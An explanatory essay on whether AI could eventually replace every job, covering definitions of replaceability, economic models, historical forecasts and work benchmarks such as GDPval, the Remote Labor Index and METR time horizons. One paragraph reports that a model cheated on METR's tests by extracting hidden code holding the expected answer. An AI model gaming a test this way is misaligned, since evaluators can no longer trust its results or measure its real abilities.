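# Could AI Eventually Replace Every Job, and How Should People Plan Careers Without Knowing?

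## What does it mean to say that a job can be replaced?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, calculating, planning or recognising what is in a picture. When combined with robots, it can also do some manual work. Economists, AI developers and politicians disagree about how much paid work AI will take over, and some think it could eventually take over all of it. The disagreement is harder to follow because "AI can replace this job" can mean that AI is able to do the work, that it costs less than a worker, that employers will choose to use it, or that people can no longer earn a living from the work. Proof of one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

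### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is a single piece of work, such as reading a scan or connecting a telephone call. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do, and an occupation is a family of similar jobs. When machines take over a task, what happens to the job depends on the other tasks in it. Telephone operators did little besides connect calls. The economist Leontief (1979) wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that a million long-distance calls once needed several thousand operators, then several hundred ten years later, and a few dozen twenty years after that. A financial manager's tasks are harder to separate. Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate* that a manager could have AI build financial models and keep the investment decisions, but may want to work through a model personally to understand its assumptions.

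Automation means that a machine takes over a task, while augmentation means that a person still does the task, but better or faster with a machine's help. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) illustrates the difference with carpentry. A carpenter with a power tool still builds the house, whereas plywood is made by a machine that people only tend. *Navigating the Future of Work* (2024) summarises the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's argument that augmentation has historically raised the value of labour and that too much new technology aims at substitution. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes one form augmentation could take, in which AI tools let more people, with suitable training, do valuable work in health care, law or the skilled trades. This would benefit the newcomers, but people already in those occupations might not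 benefit because they would face more competition.

Higher productivity doesn't guarantee anyone's job either. Tawil gives the example of a store that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Output per worker rises, but the number of workers falls from four to one.

Studies of AI and work often report AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Tawil describes an influential estimate by researchers at OpenAI, Wharton and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They found that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46 percent of workers, once they allowed for software that developers would probably build around it. Tawil treats such figures as an upper bound on automation. A high score does not mean that a job will be lost, because a person may keep doing a task that AI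 speeds up. For example, an accountant whose tasks are all exposed could lose every client, but could also use AI to serve twice as many.

### Four senses of "replaceable"

The word can mean any of the following, and it is of little use until the speaker says which:

- technically possible: machines can do every task in the job at least as well as a person;
- cheaper: they can do it for less than the person costs;
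- actually adopted: employers buy the machines, customers accept them and the law permits them;
- no paid role left: nobody earns a living from the work any more, whether in the old job or in a new one built around the machine.

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, give exact conditions for a whole economy. Let F(ℓ, m) be the output that an economy gets from an amount of labour ℓ and an amount of machinery m. Labour is perfectly substitutable if, for any ℓ and m, there is some extra machinery Δm for which

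F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m).

The technical condition for full automation is met if every worker could be sent home and enough machines added that output would be no lower. Machines can then do every economically useful task without human help. The condition puts no limit on Δm, the amount of machinery added, so the machines could cost a thousand times what the workers did. Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant in the strong sense only if the added machines also cost less than the bare subsistence of the workers they replace. This requires Δm < c₀ℓ, where c₀ is one worker's subsistence, ℓ is the number of workers, and a unit of machinery costs one unit to use. Well before that point, the price of machines caps wages, because a competitive employer will not pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work.

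People can lose their livelihoods even if machines never meet these conditions. In the weak version of redundancy, the market wage falls below subsistence, or F_ℓ < c₀, where F_ℓ is what one more worker adds to output and c₀ is the subsistence level. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs someone to switch on the machines every morning but has little use for other workers. Labour is still indispensable in that economy, but its wage is too low to live on.

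When employers adopt AI depends on more than its ability and price. Tawil lists professional licensing in medicine, law and finance, unsettled liability for AI's mistakes, and company data scattered across incompatible old systems, any of which can delay the adoption of AI that is both capable and cheap. Employers can also adopt AI before it does the job as well as the worker it replaces. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* mentions a relative of its reporter who lost her job because "AI could do it worse for free".

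Much of a primary-school teacher's job involves text, such as planning lessons, marking spelling, explaining why a half is more than a third, and writing to parents. AI can draft or do most of this, and an exposure score would reflect that. But the teacher also leads thirty eight-year-olds out of the building in a fire drill, separates two of them in the playground, and notices that a talkative child has said nothing since Monday. These tasks require a capable physical presence and some knowledge of the children, and Tawil names robotics as one of the obstacles to full automation. So the whole job is not yet technically replaceable, though several of its tasks are.

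Suppose that a company builds a robot that can do the whole job and leases it out at ten times a teacher's salary. The job would then be technically replaceable, but a school that can hire a teacher would have no reason to lease the robot. Software can do the marking for pennies, but that saves the school money only if it can pay for fewer teacher hours, and each class still needs an adult in the room. The school could cut hours by making classes bigger. If help with marking and planning let each teacher take forty children instead of thirty, a school with 120 pupils would need three teachers instead of four, even though machines taught none of the lessons.

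Even if the robot then cost less than a teacher's salary, adoption would still depend on a law that allows a class without a qualified adult, on an insurer, and on parents, some of whom would refuse at any price. Whether a robot can replace a teacher may also vary from place to place. A village school that cannot recruit anyone compares the robot with having no teacher, and may want it years before a city school with forty applicants for every post.

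If every school did adopt it, somebody might still be paid to sit in the classroom, keep order and comfort children who are crying. That job might not require a teaching degree or pay a teacher's salary. The number of adults working in schools would change little, but much would change for someone who had trained for four years to teach.

### "Eventually" and "within my career"

At a 1961 panel, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky bet that an IBM computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, reprints the exchange.

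A student is in Pierce's position. The claim that AI will eventually replace a job has no deadline, so it can't be shown to be false by any particular year. But whether a degree, a loan or a first job turns out to be worthwhile depends on what happens in particular years. Someone who is 18 in December 2026 and works until 67 will retire in about 2075. If that person starts teaching in 2031 and machines replace teachers in 2090, the claim that teaching is replaceable will have been true but will have made no difference to their career. If machines replace teachers in 2036, they will have only five years of teaching salary to make up for four years of training.

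After machines become able to do a job, it can take as long as a career for them to do it more cheaply than people. Korinek and Juelfs assume that the cost of human-replacing machines halves every two years. The wait is then 2 log₂(c_m/c₀) years, where c_m is the initial cost of replacing a unit of labour in its most expensive use and c₀ is the subsistence cost of a worker. If these are $1 billion and $1,000, the wait is about forty years, so machines that could do anything in 2035 would not undercut the last human worker's subsistence until 2075. If the initial cost is $1 million, the wait is twenty years. Tawil notes that AI already does many tasks more cheaply than people, so for much desk work there may be no wait.

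### Keynes, Simon and Leontief

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes warned of a "new disease", technological unemployment, which sets in when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary. He predicted that by 2030 living standards in the advancing countries would be four to eight times as high and the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly so, provided that there were no important wars and no important growth in population. People would share the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week. Keynes was forecasting shorter hours, and he did not describe machines that could do all the work. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls his prediction about work "far off the mark". Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) suggests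 that such forecasts fail because they assume people's wants will stop growing, while technology keeps supplying new things to want.

The most quoted prediction on this subject is by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often cite it to Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), which would put the deadline at 1985, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and quotes the passage that follows. There Simon wrote that machines would "technologically" be able to do any work, but that people would "economically" keep a comparative advantage in some of it. This means that people would give up less of other things by doing that work than machines would, even if the machines were better at everything. Simon had in mind work on rough ground such as earth-moving,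 some unstructured problem-solving, and face-to-face services. So Simon predicted that every job would become technically replaceable and that paid roles would remain. The technological prediction missed its date by decades, but Langlois, looking back in 2002, thought that the 1960 article's account of how people and machines would divide the work had held up remarkably well.

Simon also saw that the answer depended heavily on the time horizon. Robert Heilbroner feared that automation would lead to unemployment or glut in the long run. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, Simon replied that they meant different things by "long run". He was concerned with his own generation and his children's, and left Heilbroner to worry about incomes in 2046. A US government commission on automation took a similarly calm view that year. *Why Are there Still So Many Jobs* quotes its conclusion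 that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The commission still recommended a guaranteed minimum income and government jobs for the hardest cases.

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel prize-winning economist, was more worried. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he argued that human labour would lose its place as the most important factor in production, just as horses had lost theirs on farms before tractors replaced them all. In a newsletter that year, reproduced by Conversable Economist, he added that lower wages would not save people's jobs, because feeding horses less oats could not have saved theirs. But he had also written in 1979 that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote, and he wanted them to vote for shorter hours and income support. US unemployment stood above 10 percent from September 1982 to June 1983 and has since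 spent several long spells at 5.5 percent or lower. This counts against Leontief's fear that unemployment would climb steadily, but he gave no date, so it doesn't rule out his prediction or settle whether people can be replaced as horses were.

### The camps in 2026

Tawil sorts people in the current debate into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is among the alarmed. He has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Transformer reports his figure for unemployment as 10 to 20 percent. The bank Goldman Sachs expects unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust.

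The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are in the patient camp. They call AI a "normal technology" and expect its large economic effects to take decades. They doubt that AI will soon be reliable enough to trust with whole jobs. Others in this camp point out that factories needed more than forty years to reorganise around electricity.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is among those excited about AI, and claims that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". The economist David Autor is also in this group, but conditionally. He argues that AI could rebuild middle-skill work if societies use it well, and says explicitly that this is a possibility, not a forecast.

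These people are often answering different questions. Amodei and the Princeton pair disagree about what AI will be able to do, and what employers will adopt, within a student's first years of work. Andreessen can accept that both will advance rapidly and still deny that paid roles will run out. Anton Korinek, whom Tawil counts among the alarmed, makes an argument that doesn't depend on AI advancing soon. He told Transformer that sufficiently capable machines would learn any newly invented job faster than people could, leaving displaced workers "nothing to switch to".

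Many economists are unsure whether AI will substantially raise unemployment. In May 2026 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of them whether it would do so in advanced countries over ten years. Weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than one in ten agreed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). Nearly 70 percent, however, expected AI to make the returns to education substantially harder to predict.

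## Why might AI eventually be able to do every job?

The argument that AI could eventually do every job doesn't depend on how good AI is today. It has four premises:

1. Brains and bodies do all human work, and they are physical systems.
2. Whatever a physical system does, some machine could do too.
3. Research and investment will continue until people have built those machines.
4. The cost of the machines will fall until they are cheaper than workers.

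If all four are true, machines will one day be able to do every job for less than a person costs. The argument doesn't establish whether employers would use them, or whether people would still find some kind of paid work.

The argument also gives no date. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defends a similar argument for human-level AI and says that such AI will arrive "before long", meaning within centuries. He would be surprised to see it within thirty years, and puts the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over half.

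The claim that AI could do every job depends mainly on premise 2. Premise 1 also covers all work, but few people dispute it except those who think the mind is partly non-physical. Premises 3 and 4 could hold for some occupations and fail for others. Premise 2 allows no exceptions, so it would be false if people had even one ability that no machine could ever have. If somebody would pay for that ability, there would be at least one job that AI could never do.

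### Brains and hands as machines

Chalmers gives two reasons to think that a machine could match the brain. The first is that the brain, like every other organ, consists of parts that interact according to laws, so a close enough simulation of the parts should reproduce what the brain does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. He admits that evolution might have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat.

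Many jobs also involve physical tasks. Korinek and Juelfs start from the idea that the brain is a computing device, and add sensors and moving parts for the physical work. Human limbs are soft, yield under pressure and have a sense of touch, which engineers find hard to copy. But a hand is a physical object, and no known law of nature prevents people from building one as good.

Several philosophers have argued that computers can't match the mind. J.R. Lucas based his case on Gödel's theorem, a result about what formal systems can't prove, and Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that AI need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses such processes, engineers could build a device that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block object that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still lack understanding or consciousness.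 Even if they are right, a machine could produce a correct payroll for an employer without understanding it. The remaining objection is that a non-physical mind acts on the brain in ways no machine could reproduce. Chalmers finds little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter settled.

The reply to Penrose makes premise 2 easier to defend but less informative, because it counts almost anything as a machine. Suppose that only a device made of living neurons could do a nurse's work. Premise 2 would still be true, but the device might need twenty years of upbringing and cost as much as a nurse, which would make premise 4 false. Anyone who accepts premise 2 on this broad definition should be less confident that the machines will be cheap.

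Korinek and Juelfs answer six common objections to the idea that human labour could become redundant. One is that people are innately superior at some things. They reply that no physical or economic law keeps machines below human intelligence or dexterity, whereas brain size does limit people. Another is that new work has always appeared since the Industrial Revolution. They point out that this record covers only 250 years, and that living standards barely moved for much of humanity before then. A third is that an economy needs wage-earners to buy what it makes. But people can also spend income from capital or benefits, and firms can buy machines to make more machines. The other three concern the supposedly fixed number of jobs, comparative advantage, and the preference for having a human provide some services. These are about wages and demand, so they could be right even if machines could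 do everything.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, but may not be able to explain how. Knowledge that people gain by practice and can't fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. Economists call the difficulty of automating it Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Tacit knowledge was a serious obstacle to automation while programmers had to write a rule for every situation a machine might encounter.

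*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) quotes a 2003 paper by David Autor and colleagues, which gave driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque as examples of tasks that didn't follow explicit rules. Within ten years, engineers had automated much of both. For handwriting, they collected samples in many styles and measured how well a program read them, so nobody had to explain how people read. Baxter, a $22,000 robot, could do little more than pick things up and move them, but a worker could teach it a task by moving its arms through the motions, without describing them in words.

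AI can learn from examples only if they exist, and a lot of skilled work leaves no record. Frey and Osborne's *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), a reappraisal of their earlier paper, notes that the internet has few pictures of people taking pictures, although somebody took every picture on it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect experts to fill such gaps. They describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior professionals, acting rationally, turn their own experience into training data for the systems that will replace them. If a thousand plumbers wore cameras for a year, the footage would show much of what they can't explain, but not what they feel through the wrench. A robot would have to learn that by practising, as an apprentice does. So tacit knowledge can make a job slow and expensive to automate, but it isn't a reason to think a machine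 could never learn the job.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but thought it "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Moravec's paradox is that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

The usual explanation is that evolution has had far longer to refine seeing and grasping than mathematics. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, uses this idea to measure how exposed tasks are to AI. People should differ little in a skill that evolution has perfected, so tasks at which people differ widely should be easier for AI. Schaal had AI models score about 19,000 tasks on how much people differ at them, how much digital data exists, how much tacit knowledge the task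 needs, and how efficiently the brain handles it compared with a neural network. Management, science and engineering came out as the most exposed occupations, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. The scores correlate at 0.72 with an earlier index of what language models could speed up, though this agreement is less impressive because AI models did the scoring for both.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox. He writes that nobody has tested it, that its evolutionary explanation is dubious, and that it reflects which problems AI researchers think are worth working on. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, rarely come up as examples. He also thinks the paradox gives false comfort about robotics, because it can't predict which problems will be hard.

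Moravec argued that it is harder to give machines a one-year-old's perception and mobility than adult-level performance on intelligence tests. Even if he was right, his paradox describes only the order in which abilities become automatable. Evolution produced one-year-olds by physical means, which suggests that machines could eventually have the same skills. Machines may be able to do a financial analyst's job before a plumber's, but the paradox gives no reason to think they will never do both.

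### What happened to the abilities that were supposed to be safe

Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper is the best-known attempt to list what machines could not do. It named three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Frey and Osborne measured each occupation's need for these with nine items from a US government database, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then used an algorithm to extend the labels to 702. They estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They thought machines were unlikely to overcome the bottlenecks in "the next decade or two", or until sometime between 2023 and 2033, but didn't claim that the bottlenecks would last forever.

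They also expected the bottlenecks to be overcome in a certain order. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers are most likely to be automated?* (2015) quotes their view that people's advantage in perception and manipulation could eventually diminish, so that computers would gradually take over maintenance and repair. They thought management, business and finance were safest because those jobs needed creative or social intelligence, but so far the order has been nearly the reverse.

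Of the bottlenecks to automation, AI has made the most progress on creative intelligence. In 2013 Frey and Osborne rated journalists, software engineers and art directors as low-risk. Ten years later they conceded that AI could recombine existing ideas well enough to do much creative work, though they still doubted that it could make conceptual leaps. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) reviews what has happened to each bottleneck since. It cites a 2024 study in which people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 as at least as funny as jokes by humans, and Spotify's 2026 announcement that most of its developers now only review code that AI has written.

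AI has also acquired much of what counts as social intelligence in writing. In a 2025 study cited by Broady and colleagues, several language models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 percent for people. But taking a written test is very different from calming a frightened patient. Frey and Osborne's rule in 2023 was that AI can potentially do any task a person can do remotely, but that people will still be needed for relationships built in person.

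Of the barriers to automation, perception and manipulation have weakened least. Robots have still improved a lot. Broady and colleagues describe Atlas, a humanoid robot that walks, grasps and recovers dropped objects using a single AI model, and a four-legged robot that plays badminton. But a robot that fails one time in twenty can still give a successful demonstration, while a care home could not use one that dropped residents that often. Frey and Osborne thought in 2023 that this intolerance of mistakes was the main obstacle to using AI in the physical world.

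A job can also be automated when machines still lack an ability that people use to do it. Electric streetlights, first switched on at each lamp and later controlled from substations, replaced lamplighters without anyone building a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Frey and Osborne point out that someone who had checked the lamplighter's tasks one by one would have concluded that the job was safe. Similarly, the robotics firm Kiva Systems put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could find their way around. To do every job, then, machines would need only to produce the results that customers pay for, and they could do so without some human abilities.

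Employment followed the 2013 list better than the abilities did. Broady and colleagues studied 70 occupations and found that, between 2019 and 2024, employment rose by an average of 8 percent in those that Frey and Osborne had rated low-risk, and fell by 6 percent in the moderate-risk group and 3 percent in the high-risk group. This is weak evidence that the forecast was right, because the occupations all had very high or very low scores on a separate AI measure and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period.

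### Judgement without data

Frey and Osborne's main example of a conceptual leap is Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal he presented as art. Studying earlier paintings would not have suggested it, and they ask what instruction could have led an AI to produce it. They also mention an amateur who, with a computer's help, beat a strong Go program in 2023 by using tactics absent from its training. A machine that learns from the past may fail in new situations, and handling those is a large part of what senior people do.

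Catalini and colleagues agree that only people used to be able to handle situations too new for anyone to assign probabilities. They expect this to change gradually as AI systems learn to simulate events that have never happened and to run experiments. A simulation can mislead if its assumptions are wrong, so machines would sometimes have to try things in the real world and wait for the result, as people do, which could be slow. But people have no data about unprecedented situations either. They reason from analogies and are often wrong, and a machine would only have to do as well as they do to replace them.

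### Someone has to check the work

Catalini and colleagues think the scarce resource will be people's capacity to check AI's work. In their model, growing compute and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much more slowly. They think this is why people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which take seconds to check. If AI writes a structural report on a bridge in a minute and an engineer needs two days to check it, making the AI faster saves the firm almost nothing.

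AI could check the work of other AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that systems with the same blind spots would approve each other's mistakes. This matters less where there is a clear way to test whether an answer is right. Frey and Osborne give the example of a made-up reference, which software can detect with a search. For a bridge design or a treatment plan, the test may take years. The people who can check such work learned how by doing junior work, so if AI takes over the junior work, fewer people will be able to check it.

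This is a good reason to expect people to stay involved for longer than AI's abilities alone would suggest, but it doesn't show that there is a job machines can't do. Hospitals rely on a surgeon's training, a track record and having someone to hold responsible, rather than rechecking everything the surgeon does. A machine could build up a track record, and an insurer could cover its mistakes. *The End of Work?* (2026), from the American think-tank AEI, objects that some decisions need a person who takes responsibility. That is true under present laws and customs, which people can change. Employers may also skip the checking. Catalini and colleagues fear that many will, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk.

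Someone would still have to tell the machines what people want. In Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar think this will be the last human occupation, and that it too will end once computers understand people completely. But this work might not be an occupation, since customers already say what they want without being paid.

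### Could people keep up, or progress stop?

People might improve too. Chalmers considers drugs, genetic changes, surgery and brain implants, but expects the brain's speed and organisation to limit any enhancement that keeps a biological core. Korinek and Juelfs add that enhancement may be too expensive to help the median worker much. Enhancement could delay the point at which machines match people, but to stay ahead, people would have to keep improving as fast as the machines.

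Premise 3 could fail if progress stopped, which Chalmers says could happen through disaster, loss of interest or deliberate prevention. The economist Ben Jones, quoted by AEI, expects that owners and workers would try to block very rapid change if it were about to make their equipment or skills worthless. In *How Progress Ends* (2025), a book covering a thousand years of technology, Frey argues that progress depends on a balance between decentralised innovation and the bureaucracy needed to scale it up, according to INET Oxford's *Carl Benedikt Frey*. A fifty-year halt would matter enormously to anyone working during it, but the word "eventually" allows for such a delay, so only a permanent halt would make the conclusion false.

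Researchers in the field also struggle to tell when progress is about to stop. In 2023 Frey and Osborne suggested that language models might already be near their limit, because training data was running short and more computing power might not yield worthwhile gains. Developers have since handed much of their coding to such models, so the forecast looks wrong, at least for software.

Some occupations are too small to attract much investment. Few investors would pay for a robot that only embalms bodies, for example. If each occupation needed its own invention, the last few might never be automated, so premise 3 probably requires machines that can learn almost any job, as a person can.

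Premise 4 looks stronger for thinking than for physical work. Korinek and Juelfs cite an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second would match a human brain, given the right software. Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost more than $1 billion, exceeded 10¹⁸ operations per second. By that estimate, it had the power of about a thousand brains, at roughly $1 million each, but lacked the software. The assumption that costs halve every two years comes from computer chips. According to *The Future of Employment*, robot prices had fallen by about 10 percent a year for decades, a rate that halves them every six and a half years. At that rate, a thousandfold fall takes about 66 years, compared with 20 at the pace of chips. Neither trend has to continue, and a machine that is too expensive for one job may be cheap enough for another.

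### How much a record of failed limits proves

Tuncdogan and Acar argue mostly from history that AI could eventually do all jobs. Some people thought computers would never beat the best chess players, but one did in 1997. Others said the same about Go, until 2016. AI has since passed law exams, read X-rays and won art prizes, so Tuncdogan and Acar expect it to overcome its remaining limits too.

Such a record supports a prediction about the next limit much better than one about all of them. Suppose that n proposed limits have been tested and all have fallen, that each has the same unknown chance of falling, and that before the first test every value of that chance was equally likely. The probability that the next k limits all fall is then

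(n + 1) / (n + k + 1).

After AI has overcome ten limits, the probability that it overcomes the next one is 11/12, or 92 percent. The probability that it overcomes all of the next twenty is 11/31, or 35 percent. Even 35 percent may be too high, because the remaining limits are probably harder. On the other hand, one general learning method could overcome many at once.

The record is also selective. Chess and Go are on the list because machines won, but robots in a cluttered house still have trouble with the dexterity of a small child, which Moravec named as hard for machines in 1988. Optimists also have a poor record, starting with Herbert Simon's twenty-year deadline, and Chalmers thinks their failures should make people noticeably less confident. History is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who calls an ability safe from automation merely because no machine has it yet, but it can't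 show that every ability can be automated. That claim depends on the physical case for premise 2.

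## How close is AI to doing whole jobs, and when do forecasters expect it?

The physical case for full automation doesn't show when it would happen. Researchers have tried to measure how close AI is by testing it on work that people were paid to do, and the results differ widely. AI's work is at least as good as a professional's more than four times in five on one test, but good enough less than one time in six on another.

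### Single pieces of office work

OpenAI's GDPval test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) consists of tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience took from their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including editors, social workers, estate agents and shipping clerks, and take an expert about seven hours on average. The AI model gets a written request and any files it needs, and produces a finished piece of work, such as a document or spreadsheet. Experts then compare this with a professional's version without knowing which is which.

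In the first results, from September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert's work 47.6 percent of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 83 percent.

Newer models are harder to compare with people. The launch results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include no GDPval score, but they do include AutomationBench, a test of work in business software. Astra scored 41.4 percent on it, up from 18.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* still uses the GDPval tasks, but ranks models against each other. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led, 136 points ahead of July's Claude Opus 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, the newer model would win about 69 percent of their comparisons. So models have kept improving at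 these tasks, but the ranking doesn't show how they now compare with experts.

A score of 83 percent doesn't mean that AI could do 83 percent of a job. In one task, the model plays the sound technician for a touring band and has to draw a one-page stage plan. The model is told that the drummer sings, who wears an earpiece and where each loudspeaker should go. A real technician has to find this out, run the cables and deal with any microphone that fails during the show. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on such self-contained tasks would not imply that AI can automate whole professions. GPT-5.4's work was also worse than the expert's about one time in six, so an employer who can't predict when that will happen has to check all of its work.

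### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a whole job. It contains 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, along with the original instructions and files. The projects include animations, building plans, product designs and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

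When the test came out in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 38 projects, or 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 have been released since then, so the best models can probably do more now.

Some of the improvement may come from greater resources. The earlier agents could spend up to $30 on a project, while Fable 5 could spend up to $150. It also had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised its work until it approved it or the money ran out. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, because most attempts fail. That is more than the average freelancer charged, even without the cost of checking the work. Actual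 spending was lower, since most projects finished below the limit, but AI isn't necessarily cheaper than a freelancer for the projects it can do.

One reason for the low scores is that models still have trouble operating professional software and judging the results. Asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 17.9 percent, compared with 6.25 percent from the human evaluators. The AI's score was higher partly because spotting a mismatch like this requires opening the 3D file and looking at it.

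The Remote Labor Index omits a lot of remote work, so the 15.8 percent figure doesn't estimate how much remote work AI could do. Its projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the exclusions include physical labour, work whose results take a long time to appear, and work that requires direct contact with clients, which rules out tutoring and customer service. Mazeika and colleagues also left out back-end programming because it was hard to evaluate on their platform, although coding is one of AI's strengths.

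### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would, so a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for 40 hours.

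Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. If β is 1, a model that succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks succeeds 80 percent of the time on ten-hour tasks, but reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks.

In March 2025 the horizon of the best models was about 50 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks to its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is down to 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours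 in the summer of 2028. If the doubling time went back to seven months, it would reach that length in early 2030.

The trend is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour estimate could mean anything from 17 to 92 hours. The same proportional increase in task length can also mean different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

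Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, and in one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR didn't consider either figure reliable.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The human completion times come from skilled people who are new to the project and need longer than someone who already knows it. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people.

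METR's November update included some tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A working-week horizon in software is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do in a week of an architect's work.

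### AI inside a real job

Programmers at an AI company work on large, familiar projects with colleagues, so their work is a useful comparison with the tests. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, 2026). Programming is the kind of work AI does best, so if a leading AI company still needs people for most code changes, other offices are unlikely to be close to running without people.

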